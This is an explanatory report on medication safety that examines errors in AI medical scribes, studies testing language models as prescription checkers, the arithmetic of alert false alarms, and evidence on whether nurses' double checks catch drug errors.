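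Users' reports also suggest that medicines are a particular weakness. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed clinicians' feedback at a large American health system and found that the most significant transcription errors concerned medication and treatment. Like incident reports, such feedback can't give an error rate. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of 141 British family doctors who use scribes, 38% said that errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which a scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

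### Do people write better notes?

An error rate for AI scribes is hard to interpret without one for doctors, who also mishear and forget. In the broadest comparison so far, 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them (UW Medicine, 2026). The clinicians' notes scored higher in every category, including accuracy. The gap was especially large for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3 (The Hospitalist).

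Several of the recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the doctor and patient wore masks. Scribes will encounter these conditions, so it was fair to test them. But the clinicians wrote their notes from a recording, without a patient to look after, so the notes may have been better than a busy doctor's.

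The scores also measure a note's overall quality, not its medication errors, and raters don't always agree on them. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note barely correlated. They also cite a scribe vendor's own comparison, which reported fabrications in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The vendor has an interest in the result, but the figure for physicians is a reminder that their notes aren't a perfect standard.

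### What a camera adds

AI scribes miss some information because nobody says it aloud. When a pharmacist asks what a patient takes, the patient may hold up a box instead of naming the medicine. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten Australian pharmacists wore camera glasses while acting out such interviews, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote the medication history from the video.

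With video and sound from 100 interviews, the system made 46 errors in 2,160 data points, such as a drug's name, strength or purpose. With only the sound, the same model made 410. Almost all of the extra errors were omissions, which rose from 10 to 358. The model got the strength and form right for 97% of medicines with the video, but only 28% without it.

Menz and colleagues counted an omission when the model marked a detail as missing even though it was in the recording. A pharmacist reading the history would therefore at least know to check that entry.

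The camera did less to prevent wrong information. There were 36 such errors with video and 52 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case, the system recorded the prostate medicine dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin, which contains a bladder drug instead of dutasteride. In another, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

An accuracy of 98% still meant 46 errors in 100 interviews, or nearly one for every two patients. The conditions were also favourable, with good lighting, new labels and patients who had all brought the packages. However, the researchers had refined their instructions using video, so better instructions might have improved the audio-only results.

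### Five ways a scribe gets a medicine wrong

Most of these errors fall into five types according to how they arise. The table's last column is a judgement about who would notice each error if someone read the draft aloud before the patient left. None of these studies tested that.

| Type of error | How it happens | Example | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound substitution | The software replaces a word with one that sounds similar | Cetraben becomes cetirizine | The clinician, or the patient if the reader says what the medicine is for |
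| Filled blank | The software invents an answer that it could not hear or that nobody gave | An inaudible reply becomes an aspirin allergy | The patient |
| Option hardened into an order | The software records a possibility as a decision | Two alternative antibiotics become two prescriptions | The clinician, and perhaps the patient |
| Lost retraction | The software keeps something that the speaker took back | The note records a thumb splint that the doctor had decided against | The clinician |
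| Omission | The software leaves out something that someone said or showed | The patient's allergy status is missing | Possibly nobody |

The lost retraction occurred in a single consultation in Fox and colleagues' audit. The doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, but notes from two of the products recorded that the patient had received the thumb splint. The same could easily happen with a dose. If a doctor says "methotrexate 10 mg, no, let's start with 7.5", both numbers are in the transcript, and the scribe has to work out that the second replaces the first.

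The types sometimes overlap. The halved paracetamol dose is technically an omission, because the note left out the word "two". But the remaining instruction was complete and looked normal, so it reads like a deliberately lower dose. The spouse's anxiety medicine doesn't fit any of the five types, because the scribe identified the drug correctly but assigned it to the wrong person.

### What reading the draft aloud would catch

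Traditional read-back works because the person who gave the order hears it again while they still remember it. In a consultation, the patient can confirm the current medicines and allergies in the note, and the doctor can confirm the new prescriptions. So the doctor could read the allergies and current medicines to the patient, then check the new prescriptions against what they decided to prescribe.

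This would probably catch most of the blanks that the scribe filled in. A patient who hears "you're allergic to aspirin" can say that they aren't, while a doctor reading alone might assume the patient had mentioned the allergy. It would also catch many options that the scribe recorded as decisions, since a patient expecting one antibiotic may well ask why there are two.

Mix-ups between similar-sounding drugs are harder to catch when the doctor reads the names aloud, because the listener can mishear the same name the software misheard. It helps to say what each medicine is for, since most pairs of drugs that people confuse have different uses. A patient who came for dry skin will notice if the doctor reads out "cetirizine, for hay fever".

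Knowing a drug's purpose doesn't help tell two drugs apart if both treat the same condition. Koczmara and colleagues describe a haematologist who ordered argatroban, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who had reacted badly to another blood thinner. The surgeon heard Orgaran, a different drug for the same problem. When the pharmacist phoned to check, the haematologist thought the pharmacist had said "argatroban" and confirmed the order. Spelling out the name would have been safer.

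Reading out the paracetamol dose as "500 mg up to four times a day" may not be enough, because it sounds reasonable. "One tablet, up to four times a day" would be easier to compare with what the doctor just told the patient.

Omissions are the main weakness of read-back, because nobody can read out something that isn't in the note. A fixed list of headings would help. If the draft always has a line for allergies and the software writes "not recorded" when it has no answer, the doctor will see the gap while reading. Headings won't reveal that one medicine is missing from a longer list, so the doctor has to ask, "Is there anything else you take?"

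A full note would take too long to read aloud, but the medicines and allergies might not. In Regina, reading back about six orders per patient took 34 seconds. Meijer and de Jong's scribe produces its draft within a minute, so the patient could still be in the room. Reading back would take some of the time the scribe saves, and it is doubtful that doctors would keep doing it, since hospital staff often skip the read-backs they are already supposed to do.

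### How a wrong note affects later prescriptions

Once a doctor signs a note, other people and programs treat it as a source. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) lists several ways an error can then spread: another clinician may act on the note, a later note may copy it, a referral may summarise it, or an AI tool may use it as input. A wrong dose in one note can therefore end up on the next medication list. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens, but doctors already spread errors by copying and pasting old notes.

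A scribe may spread some errors more quickly, because the same software can draft the note and suggest the orders. If it has mistakenly recorded two antibiotics as prescriptions, it could also prepare an order for each. The doctor would then see a note and two orders that agree, though all three came from the same mistake.

An invented allergy can stay in a patient's record for years. If someone copies the aspirin allergy into the patient's allergy list, prescribing software may warn every later doctor against aspirin, and those doctors have no easy way to find out that the entry began with an inaudible answer. Handwriting stays on the page for someone to check, but the system at Meijer and de Jong's hospital deletes the recording after a week. Keeping the transcript would help with some errors, but it wouldn't show that the speech recognition had misheard a word.

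Access to the record could also make an old error harder to correct. A scribe that uses the chart to interpret "diuretic" relies on the chart being right. If the chart lists a wrong drug from an earlier visit, the scribe might record that drug again at the next visit, even if the patient names the right one. Fox and colleagues didn't test what scribes do when the conversation and the record disagree, because none of the products in their study had access to a record.

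Omissions also weaken later checks. Suppose the woman with rheumatoid arthritis tells a hospital doctor that she takes methotrexate, but the scribe leaves it out of her medication list, which is then copied into the discharge letter. A few weeks later, a doctor who has only that list prescribes trimethoprim for a urinary infection. Together, the two drugs can dangerously suppress the bone marrow. Prescribing software can warn about this combination, but only if her record includes methotrexate.

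## How well does AI find errors in prescriptions?

Prescribing software warns about methotrexate and trimethoprim because someone has put that pair on a list of dangerous combinations. Such lists catch real errors, but they also produce so many unnecessary warnings that doctors routinely dismiss the warnings. A language model can consider a patient's whole history, so it might warn more selectively. In tests, models are good at noticing that something is wrong with a patient's medicines, but much less reliable at identifying the problem and recommending what to do.

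### How rule-based alerts work

Most software that advises on prescriptions, known as decision support, still runs on fixed rules. An allergy rule compares the new drug with the patient's recorded allergies and usually covers related drugs, so a penicillin allergy triggers a warning about amoxicillin. An interaction rule looks up each pair of medicines in a table of harmful combinations. A dose rule compares the prescribed dose with a minimum and maximum, which may depend on the patient's age, weight or kidney function.

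Interaction warnings multiply quickly because the software checks every pair. Five medicines make 10 pairs, and 13 medicines make 78.

A rule also uses only the information that its author specified. Suppose the woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate and her doctor adds ibuprofen, which can slow the kidneys' removal of methotrexate. Rheumatologists often prescribe the two together and monitor the patient with blood tests. A simple interaction rule shows the same warning regardless of her kidney function or whether she has had her tests. Her doctor learns nothing new from the warning if her kidneys are healthy and her tests are up to date, but it could save her life if her kidneys are failing and she has missed her tests.

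### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Doctors override an alert when they dismiss it and go ahead with the order. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, cite override rates as high as 95%. The rate alone doesn't show whether the doctors or the alerts were wrong, so the most useful studies also check whether each override was reasonable.

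In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues studied how doctors responded to prescribing alerts in outpatient clinics at a large American health system. Doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. For allergy alerts the figure was 92%, probably because allergy lists include many old or mild reactions, such as nausea after an antibiotic. For alerts about dosing in patients with weak kidneys, it was only 12%.

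In intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 81.6% of 2,448 alert overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones led to 16.5 actual or potential injuries from medicines per 100 overrides, compared with 2.7 for the appropriate ones.

Doctors who see mostly unimportant warnings tend to stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. It helps explain why two people dismissed the warnings about the 39-fold overdose in San Francisco. It can also lead people to switch the software off. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* reports that in January 2026 NHS England mentioned alert fatigue in connection with a decision-support system that had been switched off, which may have contributed to a patient's death from a paracetamol overdose.

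The same article describes research in which digital systems made medication safety processes in general practice 46% more likely to improve. However, more than 40% of the studies reported obstacles such as alert fatigue. Fixed rules can help, but their benefit depends on how many unnecessary warnings they produce.

### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

Three measures describe how well a checker works:

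- Sensitivity is the share of wrong orders that the checker flags.
- Specificity is the share of correct orders that it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are right.

Suppose a checker has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is very good, and a hospital runs 10,000 orders through it. If 100 of the orders contain a serious error, the checker catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 correct orders, which is 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are right, so its positive predictive value is 16%.

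The result depends heavily on how common errors are, even though the checker stays the same.

| Wrong orders per 10,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 20 | 19 | 499 | 4% |

High override rates can be understandable and still dangerous. If 100 orders are wrong and the checker catches 95 of them, a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would be right 84% of the time but would let all 95 errors through.

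Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct alerts only from 16% to 17%. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 99, and about half of the alerts would then be correct. A hospital choosing a checker should therefore pay close attention to how often each one flags prescriptions that are fine.

The same arithmetic makes AI test results easy to misread. Researchers usually test checkers on samples with many errors, because otherwise they would have to review thousands of correct prescriptions to find a few wrong ones. Most alerts are right on such samples, but the same software could give mostly false alarms in an ordinary pharmacy, where errors are rare.

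### A test on real NHS patients

The study by Normand and colleagues, published in December 2025, is valuable because it used real general practice records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. They selected 300 patients and excluded 23 because of problems with their data, leaving 277.

The 300 patients were chosen to cover a range of risk. One hundred had triggered at least one of ten fixed prescribing rules. Another hundred had triggered none, but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor. The last hundred had also triggered none, and the model had flagged half of them.

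One clinician with expertise in medication safety then read each record alongside the model's output. The clinician decided which of the problems the model had raised were real, whether it had missed any, and whether its recommendation was right. These verdicts were the reference standard for scoring the model. The researchers had first considered using doctors' past medication reviews. But doctors had changed medicines about equally often whether or not the review had recorded a problem, so the coded records couldn't show which patients really had a problem.

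The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients. The model had flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. It had not flagged 59 of the 71 patients without a problem, a specificity of 83.1%.

It performed less well when judged on what it had flagged. It identified all the problems correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and in 71 of those it also recommended the right action. Adding the 59 patients it was right not to flag gives 130 fully correct results out of 277, or 46.9%. Among patients who did have a problem, only 34% of the results were fully correct.

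The gap is so large because sensitivity measures only whether the model flags a patient who has a problem, whatever the reason for the flag. A patient with three problems counts as detected even if the model finds only one. In 57 patients, the model reported both real and spurious problems. In another 28, it reported only real problems but missed at least one other.

Nearly 95% of the patients the model flagged had a problem, but so did three-quarters of the whole sample. If only 5% of patients had one, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 50 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 161, so fewer than a quarter of its alerts would be right.

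### Is 100% too good to be true?

The perfect sensitivity is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before deciding what was wrong. The clinician may therefore have accepted doubtful problems that the model flagged and looked less hard for problems it missed.

Normand and colleagues tried to measure how much seeing the model's output had affected the clinician's judgement by running the model again. It flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time, but cleared only 62.9% of those it had originally cleared. From these rates, they calculated that the model's consistency could support at most 87.8% agreement. In 95.7% of patients, the clinician had agreed with the model on whether there was a problem, and they took the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of seeing its output.

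That calculation isn't conclusive, because two runs can disagree more often than either is wrong. If each run were right 93.5% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only 87.8% of patients. The model's answers probably influenced the clinician, but how much is uncertain. A better design would have had two clinicians review the records without seeing those answers.

Over ten runs, the gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two patients with identical records could therefore get very different reviews, and so could one patient whose doctor ran the review twice.

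### What the model got wrong

The researchers found 178 separate failures and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence | 51 | A patient took methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model advised withholding the methotrexate without asking a specialist, which could have caused a serious relapse |
| Applying a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | A frail 80-year-old had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model advised restarting all of them |
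| Misunderstanding how doctors prescribe | 30 | A patient took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg to make a dose of 3.75 mg. The model treated the second tablet as a duplicate |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | The model thought Monomil XL, an angina medicine, contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots |
| Choosing an unsafe way to make a change | 23 | The model advised a patient to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

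Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. A drug database would have corrected the mistake about Monomil XL, but it wouldn't have indicated that a frail woman may have stopped her heart medicines for good reason.

Some of these failures may stem more from the records than from the model's reasoning. The coded histories left out the notes in which a doctor might explain why a patient stopped a drug. A better model given the same records would still have to guess the reason, though it could flag that the reason was missing and recommend finding out. In 42 patients, the researchers faulted the model for acting too soon instead of gathering information.

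Some of the clinician's verdicts are also debatable. The model recommended that a 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment stop taking 10 mg of amitriptyline at night, and the clinician marked this as unsafe because the patient should have reduced the dose gradually. But 10 mg is the lowest standard tablet, and some doctors would also have stopped it at once. Because only one clinician reviewed the recommendations, the study can't show how often experts would disagree.

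The model missed real problems as well as reporting false ones. It did not flag that several patients taking methotrexate had no prescription for folic acid, which reduces the drug's side effects.

The clinician judged that 48.3% of the model's failures would cause no harm and 43.5% only mild harm if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. One failure was potentially severe. The model recommended stopping verapamil immediately, without accounting for the patient's need for it to control their heart rate. But these were reviews of long-term medicines, where there is usually time to correct a mistake. Bad advice about an emergency drug could do much more harm.

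The model also did worse with the patients who most need a medication review. Its average score fell from 0.83 for patients on four medicines or fewer to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Normand and colleagues repeated the test with other models that hospitals can run on their own computers. A smaller version of gpt-oss scored 0.33 on an automated scale, compared with 0.46 for the main model, and Google's medically trained MedGemma scored 0.24. Letting the main model reason for longer lowered its score slightly, because it reported more problems that weren't there. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

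### A model, a pharmacist or both?

In practice, a pharmacist would usually work with the model, so it matters how well they do together. To test this, Ong and colleagues wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties, based on errors that pharmacists had caught, and planted 91 errors in them. Six pharmacists from two hospitals in Singapore each reviewed some cases alone and others with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

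A panel of senior pharmacists and doctors had decided the correct answers. To get credit for finding an error, a reviewer had to identify the prescription that contained it, identify the problem, and recommend a suitable action that posed no significant risk to the patient.

Pharmacists working alone correctly identified 46% of the errors, and those with the model's notes identified 61%. The model alone had scored 51% when the researchers were choosing which model to use. The differences between the three approaches were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so they could easily be due to chance. With so few pharmacists, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

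Later papers may overstate the result. The reviewers in Ong and colleagues' study were pharmacists, and the overall comparison showed no significant difference. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* nevertheless cites the study as having shown significantly higher detection when physicians worked with a model.

The most encouraging result is that pharmacists with the model's notes caught 66% of the errors that could have caused serious harm, about one and a half times the share they caught alone. But the pharmacists did worse with the notes on wrong dosing regimens, one of the most common types of error in the cases, catching 43% instead of 52%. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing varies between countries and hospitals, and that the model hadn't learned from carefully selected dosing references. A pharmacist who trusted its notes might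 therefore have accepted a wrong dose that they would have questioned without them.

False alarms were a problem here too. Only 35% of the problems the model raised on its own were on the panel's list, compared with 52% for the pharmacists. Giving the model hospital guidelines and drug information to consult didn't improve its score, though it helped the four weaker models in the study.

The researchers presented their system as an alternative to rule-based alerts, but they didn't compare the two. They explained that alert software varies too much between hospitals for a standard comparison. That is reasonable, but it means the study gives a hospital that already has alerts no evidence that a language model would do better.

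### When AI recommends the treatment

Many doctors ask AI what to do before they write a prescription, instead of asking it to check one afterwards. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how dangerous that advice could be. It used 100 cases from Stanford, based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect patients' privacy. The first version covered 31 models, and an expanded version covers 45, along with four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer.

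For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as starting a drug or ordering a test. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions. Recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one counted as an error. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

In one case, two models gave opposite advice on whether a patient should have her next dose of the cancer drug nivolumab. She had advanced melanoma and wanted to continue treatment after a dangerous reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

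The 20 main models and the four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Omissions are hard to spot, as they are in AI scribes' notes, because a list of five sensible actions looks complete even if it lacks the blood test that would reveal a dangerous side effect. A fixed rule can catch some of them, for example by requiring a kidney test with every new methotrexate prescription, but someone has to think of the rule first.

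The omission figures need careful interpretation, though. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, so they weren't all medication errors. Asking general-purpose models for complete recommendations improved their scores, which suggests that some omissions came from brevity rather than a lack of knowledge.

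Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctor did nothing, 37% of cases would carry a risk of severe harm, more than if the doctor followed any of the models. Doing nothing is a weak comparison, since a real doctor without an AI system would look things up or wait for the specialist.

In an April 2026 experiment, 101 American physicians each handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better with access to AI but still scored below those of the leading models working alone. The physicians often left out good suggestions that the model had made. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have outscored both their actual plans and the models'.

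These results come from difficult outpatient questions that had seemed worth asking a specialist about, so the error rates don't apply to routine prescriptions. Every model also did worse when the researchers added or changed details that shouldn't have affected the answer, and real records contain many such details.

### OpenEvidence and the problem of real citations

The clinical tool OpenEvidence, which did best in the earlier test of antibiotic dosing, bases its answers on medical literature. Its maker claims that almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use it, according to *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026). In the study that the article describes, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked the tool questions about medicines. OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing a heart medicine,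 including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply.

The study shows that a tool built on medical literature can make serious mistakes, but a handful of examples is too few to show how often. *Article of Interest* (2026), a post by librarians, praises the paper for examining how accurately OpenEvidence summarises its sources, a question other research has largely overlooked.

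Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the cited papers supported the advice. In the miscarriage example, a doctor who checked only that the citation was real would have found nothing wrong.

A different study, published in *Nature Medicine*, found that general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed OpenEvidence and another clinical tool on medical questions. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence publicly accused the researchers of bias and methodological failings. Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with all four clinical tools they tested doing better than the general-purpose models. One possible reason is that the *Nature Medicine* study had the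 systems choose the best answer to a medical question, while Wu and colleagues had them write a complete plan for a patient.

In October 2026, Doximity announced that general-purpose models get doses wrong, sometimes dangerously, and that its own dose-checking tool had outperformed them (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). The warning is plausible, but the test is weak evidence that Doximity's tool is better, because the company ran it itself and had an interest in the result.

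### Would AI be a better alert?

The best argument for AI checkers is that they could fix the problems with alerts. A model could take into account the arthritis patient's latest kidney result and regular blood tests, and give no warning about her ibuprofen. It could also find problems that no rule covers. In the NHS study, only 100 of the 300 selected patients had triggered one of the ten rules, but the clinician found problems in 206. The rules had therefore missed a problem in at least 106 patients, and the model flagged all of them. A typical hospital system has far more than ten rules, so it would probably have missed fewer.

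There is also some evidence from working clinics. Normand and colleagues cite a trial of 39,849 visits in Nairobi, where clinicians with a safety checker based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

Another trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had more mixed results. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the model's most urgent warnings. They rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That is much better than the alerts doctors are used to. But clinicians followed the advice fully only 19.5% of the time and partly another 57.3%, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

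A good warning helps a patient only if it changes what the clinician does. The trial found no clear difference in prescribing between the groups with and without AI, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit. For example, the odds of correct antibiotic use with AI could have been anywhere from about half to one and a half times the odds without it.

The main objection is that models struggle to judge a patient's circumstances, which is the ability that is supposed to make them better than rules. Most of the failures in the NHS study came from such misjudgments, and a doctor takes longer to dismiss a confidently worded paragraph about the wrong problem than a pop-up. Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a doctor would still need to know how many remain.

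A more modest use of AI would be to keep the fixed rules and have a model filter their alerts. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100 wrong orders, a model discarded 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct alerts. The number of alerts would fall from 590 to 189, and almost half would be correct instead of 16%. But the model would also remove about five warnings about serious errors, and no one would know which ones. The filter would save lives only if doctors, with fewer alerts to read, acted on at least five more of the remaining 90 correct alerts than they had before. A hospital could measure this by filtering alerts on some wards and not others, while leaving alerts for the most dangerous combinations unfiltered on every ward.

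## When does a second check catch an error?

Many hospitals still require a second nurse to verify insulin, chemotherapy or any medicine for a child. A second check is most likely to catch an error if the checker works out the answer separately and isn't misled by whatever misled the first nurse. On wards, checkers rarely work out the answer separately, and the largest observational study found no clear sign that mandatory double checks reduced errors.

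### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a doctor orders 15 units of insulin, and a nurse misreads the order and draws up 5. In an independent double check, the nurse hands a colleague the vial and syringe without saying what is in them. The colleague confirms the patient's identity, reads the doctor's order, does any calculation from scratch, and then reads the vial and the syringe. The two nurses compare answers only after the colleague has found that the order is for 15 units and the syringe contains 5.

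In a primed check, the nurse tells the colleague what to expect. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* gives the example "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" If the nurse has misread the order, the colleague will still see 5 units in the syringe and agree. Even a colleague who looks at the order may see a 5 there after being told to expect one, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

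Asking "what is this?" can make a check less primed because it doesn't tell the checker which drug to expect. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026), one medication safety officer said that nurses probably often ask "can you check this morphine?" instead.

Halligan and colleagues examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required double checks for at least some medicines, and 63% said the checks must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do one or why independence matters. Many staff also prefer to check together. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential.

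There is little direct evidence that independent checking helps, and some of the best comes from outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

A second checker can calculate a dose independently and still be biased when comparing the results. ISMP Canada's *Double-Checking* (2003) describes a pharmacist who correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist also calculated 0.068 mL, then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068 because his own calculation had led him to expect that number.

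### The arithmetic of checking

The share of doses still wrong after a check equals the original error rate multiplied by the chance that the checker misses an error. If 10% of doses are wrong and the checker catches 95% of the errors, 10% × 5% = 0.5% of doses are still wrong, or 5 in 1,000 instead of 100.

ISMP uses this calculation to show how much a double check can achieve. But the two studies behind its 95% figure tested pharmacy work, where a checker can examine the order and the finished product. ISMP's table also includes a study of anaesthesia with a detection rate of 58%, which would leave 42 of the 100 errors.

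The calculation also ignores that some errors are easier to miss than others. ISMP Canada credits John Senders, a professor at the University of Toronto, with distinguishing endogenous from exogenous errors. An endogenous error, such as a slip in arithmetic, arises within one person, and a second person is unlikely to repeat it. An exogenous error comes from something outside the person, such as a confusing label or a screen that displays decimal points poorly. The checker sees the same label or screen and can easily make the same mistake.

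The figures in this table are invented to show how much shared causes can matter.

| Type of error | Number of errors | Chance that the checker misses each one | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 70 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Exogenous | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Total | 100 | | 27.5 |

If the checker missed only 5% of all errors, 5 would get through. Here 27.5 do, and 24 of them are exogenous.

A third checker with the same weaknesses would reduce the number of errors only from 27.5 to about 19, because the confusing label would usually mislead the third checker too. Redesigning the label so that it caused half as many errors would reduce the number to 15.5 without extra staff.

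### Which errors do checkers notice?

Experiments with planted errors show that detection depends heavily on the type of error. In a Canadian simulation by White and colleagues, ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps that an actor had programmed. Each nurse used both the unit's existing checklist and a redesigned one. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reports that the nurses detected 51% of errors with the old checklist and 59% with the new one, but the rates for individual errors varied much more.

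| Planted error | Found with the old checklist | Found with the new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 15% | 80% |
| Wrong pump settings | 90% | 80% |
| Drug label doesn't match the order | 45% | 60% |
| Order is wrong for the patient | 0% | 0% |

Only the improvement in catching wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. The new list had a specific instruction to compare the name and number on the patient's wristband with the drug label. It also had a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but this didn't help nurses find any inappropriate orders.

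Comparing two numbers is easier than judging whether a treatment suits a patient. In McMullan and colleagues' rail task, people were likewise more accurate at matching information than at analysing it. A bedside check is therefore a poor defence against prescribing errors.

White and colleagues had also tried to make the check more independent. Nurses using the old list tended to read the order before the pump, so they knew what settings to expect. The new list made nurses copy down the pump settings first, but they found no more programming errors than nurses using the old list. The researchers concluded that the bias had moved to a later step, when the nurses compared their copied settings with the order. The second pharmacist in the interferon case made his mistake at this same step.

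*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested whether two nurses detect more errors than one. It randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in the United States to single or double checking while treating a simulated patient with sepsis. The scenario contained a wrong vial and a wrong weight-based dose.

All the pairs that double-checked caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those that single-checked. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) caught the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%). The double check helped more with the wrong vial, which a nurse could find by reading the label, than with the wrong dose, which a nurse could find only by working out the right one.

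### What happened on real wards

Johanna Westbrook, a patient-safety researcher at Macquarie University, led the largest observational study of double checks, published in 2021. Observers followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

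Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did one for 36 of those doses (1.0%). They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%.

The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a mandatory double check and 71 without. These rates are high because they counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except in timing. After adjusting for differences between the nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of an error with a double check. The result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or slight harm.

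The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. Across the hospital, that added up to about 133 nursing hours a day, at an estimated cost of A$2.7 million a year.

This study is strong evidence that a policy that requires independent checks can result in almost none. It is weaker evidence about the effect of primed checks, because only 231 doses lacked a complete check and nurses may have skipped checks for reasons that also affected the risk of error. It can't show whether independent checks work, because an error rate of about 72% based on 36 doses would be uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction. The researchers therefore combined the independent checks with the primed ones.

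The results were better where double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 doses, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.95. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so if the benefit is real, it came almost entirely from primed checks.

That fits poorly with the theory that independence makes a check work. One possible explanation is that nurses who choose to ask for a check are often unsure about something, so their colleague has a real question to answer. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But the nurses decided which doses to check, and statistical adjustment may not have removed every difference between those doses and the others.

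### A trial of independent checks

Westbrook's team has since tested independent checks in a randomised simulation, published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes doing an independent double check. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. The double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

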